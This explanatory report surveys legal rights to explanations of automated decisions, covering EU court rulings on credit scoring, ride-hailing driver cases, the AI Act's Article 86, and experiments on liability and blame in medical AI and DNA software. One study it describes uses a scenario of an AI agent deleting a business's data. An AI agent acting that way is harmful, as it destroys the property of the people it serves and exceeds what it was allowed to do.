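CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain her score. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to reveal a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had already complied,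 although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

The Vienna court had also noticed that the agency's account did not fit the facts. The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. If she had relied on the agency's account, she would not have known what to dispute.

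The agency could not pass the question on to the phone company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had decided that producing a score can be an automated decision if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

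### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. In this report's terms, she was entitled to some system explanation and some decision explanation. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. The court did not accept complexity as an excuse, and neither did the American regulator in its 2022 circular, since withdrawn.

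The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, the ranges within which different answers earn the same value, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule for comparison. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. The GDPR requires information to be concise and easy to understand, and the Court thought neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. It suggested telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an answer, which Carla's lender in the United States did not have to give, shows people which entries are worth disputing.

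But the expert had wanted the formula and the other scores so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court worried that without such a check any company could give false information, and CK already had reason to think that the agency had done so. The Court of Justice required the agency to explain how it had reached the real result if the Vienna court confirmed the discrepancy, but it did not say that CK had to be able to verify the explanation herself.

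Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute had normally denied access if it would expose a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot decide in advance what must be decided case by case.

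This gives the material to someone who can demand documents and hire an expert, which CK could not easily do. However, a company might argue that its formula falls outside the duty, because the duty covers only information the company would otherwise owe to the person, and the Court had just said that a complex formula is not a proper explanation. The data protection authority could still use its own investigative powers to demand the formula, if it chose to open an investigation.

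The Court of Justice does not decide the underlying dispute (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so the case went back to Vienna. By then, CK had spent more than five years trying to enforce a ruling she had already won over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would do the same, as Edwards and Veale predicted, but everyone in the EU can now rely on the result.

An explanation might also leave CK with no claim. If the agency had recorded the wrong address, she could have it corrected and seek compensation for any damage caused by unlawful use of her data. If the address was right and the agency had lowered her score because her neighbours paid late, she would need to show that using her address this way was unlawful.

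### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had already brought cases under the same articles of the GDPR in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. A drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, supported them. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour.

One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, which would have meant that Article 22 did not apply. The court found too little evidence that their review was more than symbolic. In the other cases, it ruled that some systems that allocated rides, set fares or scored drivers for likely fraud also made automated decisions. It ordered the companies to explain these decisions and rejected their attempts to rely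 on trade secrets.

Górski reads one of the 2023 judgments as requiring only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all decisions. A driver accused of fraud needs to know which of his trips looked suspicious. If he learns only that cancelled trips count heavily, he can't show that he cancelled one because the passenger threatened him.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber, despite a court order, had still not properly explained its decisions to dismiss two of the drivers. Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. Under Dutch law such penalties go to the people who won the order, so the drivers were entitled to this money because Uber had withheld an explanation, whether or not it had been right about the fraud. To recover lost earnings, they would still have had to show that closing their accounts was unlawful and had cost them money.

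Drivers can also use such information to contest a dismissal or as evidence in a pay dispute. A union can combine many drivers' records to look for patterns that no single driver could see, which a refused borrower with one letter cannot do.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules on 19 November 2025, in a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission's version of Article 22 would let a company automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it. Another change would let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive because the person wants the data for a purpose other than data protection. Uber might refuse a request on that ground from a driver collecting evidence for an employment tribunal. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on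 a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

The changes to Article 22 may not survive. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that they appeared to have been dropped from an early draft in the Council, which represents the member states (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The campaign group noyb counts more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have tabled to the privacy parts (*Ranking*). Until the Council and Parliament agree on a final text, the existing articles apply as the Court of Justice has interpreted them.

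### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The GDPR's right covers only fully automated decisions. If a loan officer genuinely considers the computer's score before refusing someone, Article 22 does not apply. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap with a separate right to an explanation in Article 86.

The right belongs to anyone affected by a decision that a deployer based on output from a listed high-risk AI system. The list includes systems for recruitment, education, public benefits, credit scoring and policing. Article 86 excludes one listed category, critical infrastructure such as power supply. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

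Article 86 requires the deployer of an AI system to explain the decision. If Ruth's bakery were in Vienna, she would write to the bank, which would have to explain clearly what part the AI system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The firm that built the model wouldn't have to explain anything to her under that article.

The bank might reply that its model gave her 410 points, that the bank lends to people with at least 450, and that a loan officer saw the score and followed it. This describes the model's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank could leave out the stranger's debt because Article 86 does not expressly require it to explain how the model arrived at 410. Ruth could argue that when a score decides the outcome, the main factors behind it are also main elements of the decision. The requirement that explanations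 be "meaningful" would support her argument. But legislators did not use the phrase "the logic involved" in Article 86, although it was already in the GDPR.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a fuller explanation. Member states were due to apply that directive from 20 November 2026. However, it covers only consumers, so it would not cover Ruth, who wants a van for her business.

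| Right | Decisions covered | Who must answer | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | The organisation that took the decision, or an agency whose score largely determined it | How the system used her data and how it reached the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments of consumers that involve automated use of personal data | The lender | The logic and risks of the automated assessment and its effect on the decision |
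| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, even if a human decides | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### A right that arrived before the records

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties that would help a deployer answer a request for an explanation were due to start the same day. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. They said technical standards were late and countries had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

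The postponed duties include keeping automatic logs, writing technical documentation and giving deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output. Deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them has also moved to December 2027. Until then, people could have a right to ask about a system without anyone having to tell them it exists.

In practice, Article 86 may cover very little before that date. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

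The transitional rules could exempt many systems for longer, because they exempt operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed provisions take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, "operators" includes the bank as well as the developer, so a bank that bought a model in 2026 and never altered its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

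Even once the logging duties apply, the records may not be detailed enough. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) asks what records would need to contain when an AI agent reaches a decision through a series of steps, such as searching for information and using other software. Mahale tests this on a simulated chain of four steps. The second step retrieves an item, and the fourth does what that item indicates nine times out of ten. The first and third steps have no effect on the outcome.

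To find the cause of an outcome, an investigator can change one step, replay the run and compare the results. If the later steps make new random choices in the replay, changing the useless first step appears to matter exactly as much as changing the second, because replaying from the first step also makes the second step choose at random again. Reusing the original random choices avoids this error, but is possible only if the log recorded them. Even then, in about one run in ten, changing the second step appears to make no difference because its two effects on the outcome cancel out.

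Mahale also compared two reasonable rules for identifying the step responsible, and they gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. One rule assigns responsibility to the step at which the outcome became inevitable, which it identified as the fourth step every time. The other assigns it to the step whose own action made the most difference, usually identified as the second. If different companies had supplied the two steps, the choice of rule would determine which company looked responsible. The chain is artificial, and Mahale has published a plan for testing a real system but no results, so it is unclear how often the rules would give different answers in practice.

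### Asking for lawful reasons instead

Górski thinks European law should require a different kind of explanation from those produced by tools such as SHAP and LIME. He argues that these tools serve the engineers who build models and give ordinary borrowers little they can use. In studies he cites, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output.

Under his alternative, "justifiable AI", the lender would set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the decision. He compares a bank using a credit score to a judge using an expert witness. A judge may almost always agree with the expert, but can't justify a judgment only by saying that the expert has decided.

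Babic and colleagues similarly argue for normative reasons, and their proposal has the same weakness, because the reasons a bank gives may have nothing to do with how its model reached the result. Górski suggests that large language models could write such justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules as a check. This could make the problem worse, because a bank could then attach a fluent, lawful-sounding argument to every refusal at almost no cost. Górski acknowledges that such models invent facts and that their justifications might only seem convincing. He has not tested whether borrowers given a justification contest decisions more successfully than those given a technical explanation.

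The proposal works better where the law specifies which reasons are acceptable. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. A lender that had marked an applicant down for her address would have to explain what the address showed about her income or expenses, and a court could reject the explanation. Under the American rules, a lender can give "age of automobile" as a reason without further explanation.

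### Explanations that come with instructions

The Court of Justice prefers explanations that tell people what change would have altered the result, but these have a technical weakness. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have got the loan with $14,000, so she decides to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

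Her plan assumes that the bank's answer will still hold when she is two years older, and that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. The bank's statement would still be true, since an otherwise identical applicant with exactly $14,000 would have got the loan, but it would be useless to her.

The researchers let *f(x)* be the score of an applicant with data *x*, and *t* be the pass mark. The bank suggests changed data, *c*, for which *f(c) ≥ t*. The suggestion is stable if there is a range around each value in *c* such that every applicant whose data falls within all those ranges also scores at least *t*. The researchers prove that a suggestion that is stable around neither *c* nor the applicant's present data gives no reliable information about how the model behaves.

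One proposed remedy is an Explanation Card, which states what a person can and can't conclude from an explanation. In an example based on old German loan records, the card advises an applicant without savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more would also work, that the advice fails if she opens a checking account, and that the result might change if she changes jobs or has a different number of dependants.

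They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP to understand a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, the SHAP values for age were higher among older patients, so a doctor might assume that the model would give her patient a higher risk if he were older, but it gave him a lower one. The card shows how far the prediction could move in either direction when only the age changes, and a very wide range is a sign that she shouldn't read the SHAP values that way.

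Cards can therefore expose a misleading explanation, but they can't always supply a better one. The loan example used a decision tree, which is much easier to describe than most complex models. Each explanation method and each use needs its own card. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards prevent misunderstandings. The lender also writes the card, so the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues described remains. An applicant can't check the card any more easily than the explanation it accompanies.

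Even an accurate card describes only the current model. The bank might replace that model while the applicant is still saving, and neither Article 86 nor the judgment in CK's case requires the bank to honor what the card said.

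## Medical AI and experiments on whom people blame

A borrower who is refused a loan gets an explanation after the decision. In a hospital, the explanation usually goes to a doctor while she can still reject the AI's advice. This gives her a chance to catch a mistake, but it may also mean she is held responsible if she misses one.

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary diagnostic systems, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its diagnosis as precisely as another doctor would. A doctor using the AI Colleague can check its reasoning against medical guidelines and what she knows about the patient.

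### Who pays when a doctor follows bad advice

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may be able to sue the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer. The doctor is usually liable only for negligence, which means taking less care than a conscientious average doctor would. The hospital usually owes the patient a duty under a contract, and courts typically presume fault in contract claims unless the defence proves otherwise. The manufacturer is liable if its product was defective, even if the company was careful.

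Wei and colleagues expect liability to fall as follows:

| What the doctor does | With the Oracle | With the AI Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | Nobody is liable | Nobody is liable |
| Follows wrong advice | The manufacturer, alone or with the doctor | The doctor |
| Rejects correct advice | The doctor | The doctor |
| Rejects wrong advice | Nobody is liable | Nobody is liable |

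The explanation changes only one of the four outcomes. A doctor who follows the Oracle's mistaken advice can argue that she could not have seen the flaw, and that she wasn't careless because a certified system reached the same conclusion. The AI Colleague shows its reasoning, so a court can ask whether a competent doctor would have spotted the flaw. A doctor who rejects correct advice is liable with or without an explanation, but the explanation makes her harder to defend because the patient can point to the sound reasons she ignored.

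The hospital's position changes less, since it has a contract with the patient whichever system it buys. Wei and colleagues expect many patients to sue the doctor or the hospital even when the software was at fault, because software defects are hard to prove.

The Oracle column may understate doctors' liability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects several arguments, including that a doctor can violate her duty of diligence by acting on a prediction whose basis she doesn't know. Others reply that proven accuracy is enough. If courts took the stricter view, a doctor could be negligent just for following an Oracle.

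### What the doctor stands to lose

Wei and colleagues turn the comparison into a simple model of a doctor who thinks only about lawsuits. Suppose each wrong decision leads to a claim of £100,000, the Oracle is right 70 per cent of the time, and a court would make the doctor pay a third of the claim if she had followed the Oracle's wrong advice. If she always follows the Oracle, her expected cost per patient is 0.3 × £33,333, or about £10,000. If she always rejects its advice, it is 0.7 × £100,000, or £70,000.

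In general, if *s* is the doctor's share of the bill for following wrong advice, agreeing with the system is cheaper for her whenever its accuracy is above *s*/(1 + *s*). With a share of one third, the threshold is 25 per cent, so she would protect herself by following a system that was usually wrong, though regulators would be unlikely to certify one. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors make choices to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients.

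The AI Colleague gives the doctor a reason to think, because she alone pays for mistakes. Always agreeing now has an expected cost of 0.3 × £100,000 = £30,000. If she checks each diagnosis instead, her expected cost depends on the system's accuracy *p*, her diligence *k* and the quality of the explanation *E*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model sets her chance of catching a wrong diagnosis at *k* × *p* × *E* and her chance of wrongly rejecting a correct one at (1 − *k*) × (1 − *p* × *E*). With a diligence of 0.8 and a perfect explanation, she catches 56 per cent of the system's mistakes and wrongly rejects 6 per cent of its correct diagnoses, so her expected cost falls to £17,400. If the explanation is only half as good, checking costs her £30,700, slightly more than agreeing every time.

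Wei and colleagues conclude that good explanations restore the doctor's judgment. The same figures show that she would prefer the Oracle, at £10,000, because its manufacturer pays most of the cost of its mistakes. The manufacturer would rather sell the AI Colleague. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to its manufacturer than further accuracy, because it transfers responsibility to the doctor. An explainability requirement for medical AI could therefore protect the companies it is supposed to regulate against liability. Patients might not object, since an insured doctor is easier to sue than a software company.

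The manufacturer becomes liable again if the explanation misrepresents how the system reached its conclusion. Such an explanation might make a wrong diagnosis look sound, or give such poor reasons for a correct one that a careful doctor rejects it. Wei and colleagues think the manufacturer could be solely liable in either case, because no diligent doctor could have detected the mismatch. But somebody would have to prove the mismatch, and post-hoc explanations are unreliable enough that this could take a long dispute between experts.

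The formulas are assumptions chosen for simplicity. The most important one is that a better explanation always helps the doctor to catch mistakes.

### The fear that explanations hide the humans

Wei and colleagues worry about who pays, while Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues worry about whom the public blames. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima's group fears that post-hoc explanations will draw attention away from the people who build AI systems.

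One argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame as a response to the reasons on which someone acted. A system that gives reasons for its decisions seems to act on reasons, so people may treat it as blameworthy. Explanations may also make a system seem more deliberate and capable, and psychologists have found that people blame others more when they think those others intended the harm or could have prevented it. Blaming software does not help a victim, because software has no money and cannot be meaningfully punished.

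Explanations could also shift blame to the person the decision was about. The Court of Justice prefers explanations that tell people what would have changed the result, and these appear to give people control. Lima and colleagues think people often lack this control. A woman who learns that she lacked collateral for a loan usually can't get any, yet the explanation suggests that she could have changed the result and is partly responsible for it.

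Developers decide what an explanation includes, so they can take advantage of both effects. They can emphasise the algorithm's role, or the applicant's, and leave out their own choices. They can also point to their explanations as evidence that the industry doesn't need stricter regulation. Lima and colleagues therefore want legislators to fix developers' duties in advance. Like Rudin, they prefer readable models to post-hoc explanations, and they suggest that each explanation might have to come with a statement that the AI system has no intentions of its own.

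All this was a prediction, assembled from philosophy and from experiments on related questions. Three of the four authors then tested part of it.

### What 1,153 people did with an explanation

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three online experiments. In Study 1, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a junior software developer who applied for a job at a technology company called Systemy. Systemy's AI system rejected her. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions:

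- the system gave no explanation
- it explained that Taylor lacked the necessary experience
- it explained that it had rejected Taylor because she was a woman

Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and Systemy deserved. The effect size below, partial eta squared, is the share of variation in blame that the three versions accounted for.

| Who received the blame | Effect of the type of explanation | Probability of a result this large by chance |
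|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1% | 0.26 |
| Developer | 17% | Below 0.001 |
| Systemy, which used the system | 8% | Below 0.001 |

The sexist explanation had the large effects. People who read it blamed the developer and Systemy more, while the explanation about experience made no significant difference to how much people blamed anyone. Participants had noticed the explanations, since they rated both systems that gave one as more explainable than the system that gave none. They also thought the sexist decision was much less fair, but they did not blame the system itself any more for it.

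With about 70 people in each group, Study 1 could have missed a small effect. Studies 2 and 3 moved the story to a hospital emergency room and had larger samples (406 and 538 people). The AI system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after waiting eight hours she either saw a doctor or died. Study 3 also included cases of kidney failure in which the system gave the patient's race as its reason. This is more realistic because some medical formulas for kidney disease have used race. When the researchers pooled all three studies, non-discriminatory explanations still had no effect on blame for the system, the developer or the user. Discriminatory explanations again raised blame for the developer most. Blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient had died.

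These results undercut the claim that explaining makes a machine look guilty. How much participants blamed the machine depended on whether they thought anyone could sensibly blame software at all. Some wrote that the system had made the decision and blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, while others called the idea of blaming software absurd. Participants who stressed the system's role still blamed its developer, and slightly more than others did, by about a third of a point.

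The evidence on whether explanations deflect blame is mixed. People blamed the developer no less when the explanation cited experience than when there was no explanation, but much less than when the developer admitted to discrimination. A developer who controls the explanation can choose the innocent one, as a lender can choose its baseline. The studies did not test the concern about false control, because nobody asked participants whether Taylor was to blame for her own rejection.

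The experiments also offer some support for explainability requirements. When an explanation revealed something wrong, people directed their anger at the developer and the company, which can be sued. But the explanations were one sentence long and participants had no reason to doubt them, so the experiments show how people respond to a short, credible admission of fault, which real systems rarely produce.

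### Blame that has to move

American law does not allow a jury to hold software at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how people who blame an AI reassign fault when they learn this. The researchers gave 199 Americans two cases each, from a set that included a leaked manuscript and an AI agent that deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

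In the first round, 36 per cent of those who passed the attention checks gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Three of them began with the same division of the manuscript case:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

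Many American states reduce a victim's compensation by her share of the fault. In those states, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $90,000 under the first revised division and $75,000 under the last. In a state that still bars compensation for any victim who was partly at fault, she would get nothing under any of the three.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, participants moved at least part of it to the victim or the user, although they could have moved it all to the deployer. That count includes people like the second participant, who only raised everyone's share in proportion. By a stricter measure that allows for this scaling, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers, and to the victim in 13 of those 26.

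Blaming a machine can therefore cost the injured person money, much as the person behind the wheel can be blamed for a self-driving car's crash. This is close to what Lima and colleagues feared in 2022, but explanations played no part in it. Every participant read the same description of each case, and the cost shifted to the injured person because of a rule about who can be a defendant.

### Mock jurors and doctors who overrule the machine

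Researchers have tested Wei and colleagues' prediction about liability more directly in medicine, by asking laypeople to judge invented malpractice cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

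In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with new American participants and added German participants. They included 248 German doctors because German courts usually rely on medical experts appointed by the judge.

| Average rating (higher is better for the doctor) | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
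|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it as about equally reasonable, so a doctor gained little by refusing the advice and keeping to the guidelines. These results suggest that malpractice law may encourage doctors to follow AI advice, whereas legal scholars had expected it to deter them.

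This pressure seems to be weakening in the United States, where the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, which may explain some of the change.

The penalty is easier to see in radiology, because jurors can learn that the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

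Agreeing with the AI therefore protected the radiologist only slightly, which is a problem for Wei and colleagues' argument that agreement would be good evidence of care. It protected her much more once jurors knew how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing, and only a third of them then sided with the patient.

The same research group then varied how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a scan showing a bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. When she had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors found against her. When she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 did. The patient's injury and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both versions. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in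 Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, notes that nobody has yet tested whether a double reading helps when the AI also misses the bleed.

None of these medical experiments varied the AI's explanation. The error rates came closest to an explanation, but they describe how often a system fails and give no reasons for any diagnosis. The experiments therefore did not test the most important case in Wei and colleagues' table, a doctor who follows wrong advice that came with an explanation. Evidence about the system's track record and the order in which the doctor had done her work did change jurors' minds. A performance report and an event log could supply that evidence.

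### Does an explanation help the doctor catch mistakes?

The best reply to all this is that explanations are worth requiring because they prevent harm, even if they don't settle who is to blame. Buijsman bases this argument on human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Like Robbins, he thinks reasons help a person decide when to overrule a system. Accuracy figures are a poor substitute. In one experiment he cites, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and still agreed 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. After a mistake, the hospital might also use the reasons to work out which part of the process to fix.

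Some evidence suggests that explanations help clinicians judge AI recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that gave clinicians a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who received explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the rest.

But of the 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence, the reviewers list three, including that one, that also found over-reliance or a related bias. The problem was worst when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time, as many hospital doctors are. Lima and colleagues' 2022 paper likewise cites research in which people followed algorithms too readily, partly because they trusted the explanations too much.

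Other studies find that explanations hardly change what doctors do. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* reports an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' own estimates of how much the explanation had affected them were unrelated to its actual effect. That would matter in court, where a doctor might sincerely but mistakenly testify that she had weighed the system's reasons. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy alone, then with a model's prediction, then with an explanation as well. The explanation did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their trust in it, though their confidence rose. Some clinicians who found the explanation helpful did seem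 to use it to judge when to be less sure.

An explanation that has no effect is mainly a problem when the AI's advice is wrong. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, another review, finds that clinicians perform worse when they receive incorrect advice. Michael Bernstein, who led the radiology experiments, told AJMC that an AI's mistake can cause radiologists to misread a scan they had read correctly without the AI.

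The oversight argument is therefore plausible but unproven for the explanations doctors get, and results vary too much between studies to support a general rule. This matters for liability because Wei and colleagues' scheme shifts the whole cost of following bad advice to the doctor, on the assumption that the explanation enabled her to spot it. If the explanation reassured her instead, she would pay for a mistake that the manufacturer's product had made more likely. She could avoid liability only by proving that the explanation was misleading or that no competent colleague would have seen through it.

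Having the doctor read the scan before she sees the AI's answer looks like a better safeguard for now. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research that found doctors judge most independently when the AI gives the second opinion. This requires extra reading time from the hospital, but it also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before the AI influenced her. A patient's lawyer could use that record to determine whether the doctor or the AI went wrong first.

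## US court disputes over access to proprietary software

In the United States, a patient's lawyer would request a hospital's records in discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. Federal courts order a party to produce evidence if it is relevant and producing it is proportionate to the needs of the case. When the evidence is software, the company that owns it often argues that the code is a trade secret and that a description of how it works should be enough.

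Courts have argued about that reply for more than 15 years in criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA. A defendant in these cases wants to avoid prison rather than win compensation, but like a claimant, he has been told how a system works and wants to test whether it works that way.

### How TrueAllele turns DNA into a number

A person has two variants, one from each parent, at each place on the genome that a crime laboratory examines. If a bloodstain comes from one person, an analyst can list the variants and compare them with a suspect's. But a swab from a gun might hold tiny amounts of DNA from three people. Their variants overlap, some go undetected, and stray DNA adds others, so the analyst often can't tell which variants came from whom.

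TrueAllele uses statistical simulation to estimate which DNA profiles could have produced the mixture. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data would be 1,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if they had not. The result depends on choices such as how many contributors to assume and how faint a signal to count. A real crime sample has no known correct ratio to check against, so an error can't be detected from the result alone.

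### Chubbs: a description is enough

In 2012, police in Long Beach, California, arrested Martell Chubbs for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old. A laboratory had found DNA that matched his and would also match about 1 in 10,000 African Americans. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics, the company that makes the TrueAllele software. Cybergenetics reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence.

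Chubbs's lawyer wanted to know how the program had reached such a different figure, so she asked for its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. The trial judge ordered the company's founder, Mark Perlin, to provide it. When the prosecution refused to hand it over, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*, overturned the judge's order. The court held that a defendant who wants a trade secret must first show specifically why it is relevant and necessary. Chubbs's expert had said that only the code would let him check the analysis, but he hadn't explained how he would use it. Chubbs's lawyer had received patents, articles and manuals, and her own statements showed that she understood the method. The court thought this undercut her claim that she needed the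 code to test the program.

Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months, according to a presentation by Cybergenetics. The same presentation lists the likelihood ratios that other programs calculated from his DNA data. They ranged from about 5 billion to more than a quintillion, and two versions of one program, LikeLTD, differed by a factor of more than 1,600. All of these ratios favoured the prosecution, so using a different program would probably not have helped his defence. But a lawyer who knew only that a program calculates likelihood ratios could not have predicted which of these ratios it would produce.

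### Pickett: the defence may test the code

A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion six years later. In 2017 two men had fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele linked Corey Pickett to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. A judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the program as reliable, and Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code.

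Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, look at the source code. He would have to read it on a computer the company provided, under video surveillance, take notes by hand, and accept an automatic $1 million fine for any breach of the terms. Perlin estimated that one person would take about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. Adams objected that he could not run the code under these conditions.

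In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ordered access to the code, bug reports, change logs and testing records, under a protective order to keep them confidential. Like the California court, it required the defendant to show a particular need. Pickett could show this because Adams had already read the code of a similar program.

That program was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code, Adams found that it did not carry out the method used in the program's validation studies. Two software experts told the New Jersey court that a hidden function tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The program's published description was clear but inaccurate. The medical examiner stopped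 using FST.

The judges also cited coding errors in a competing program, STRmix. Its makers replied in STRmix (2021) that some briefs in the case had described their software incorrectly. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, also arguing that it had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021)). The FST findings are therefore the safer support for the decision.

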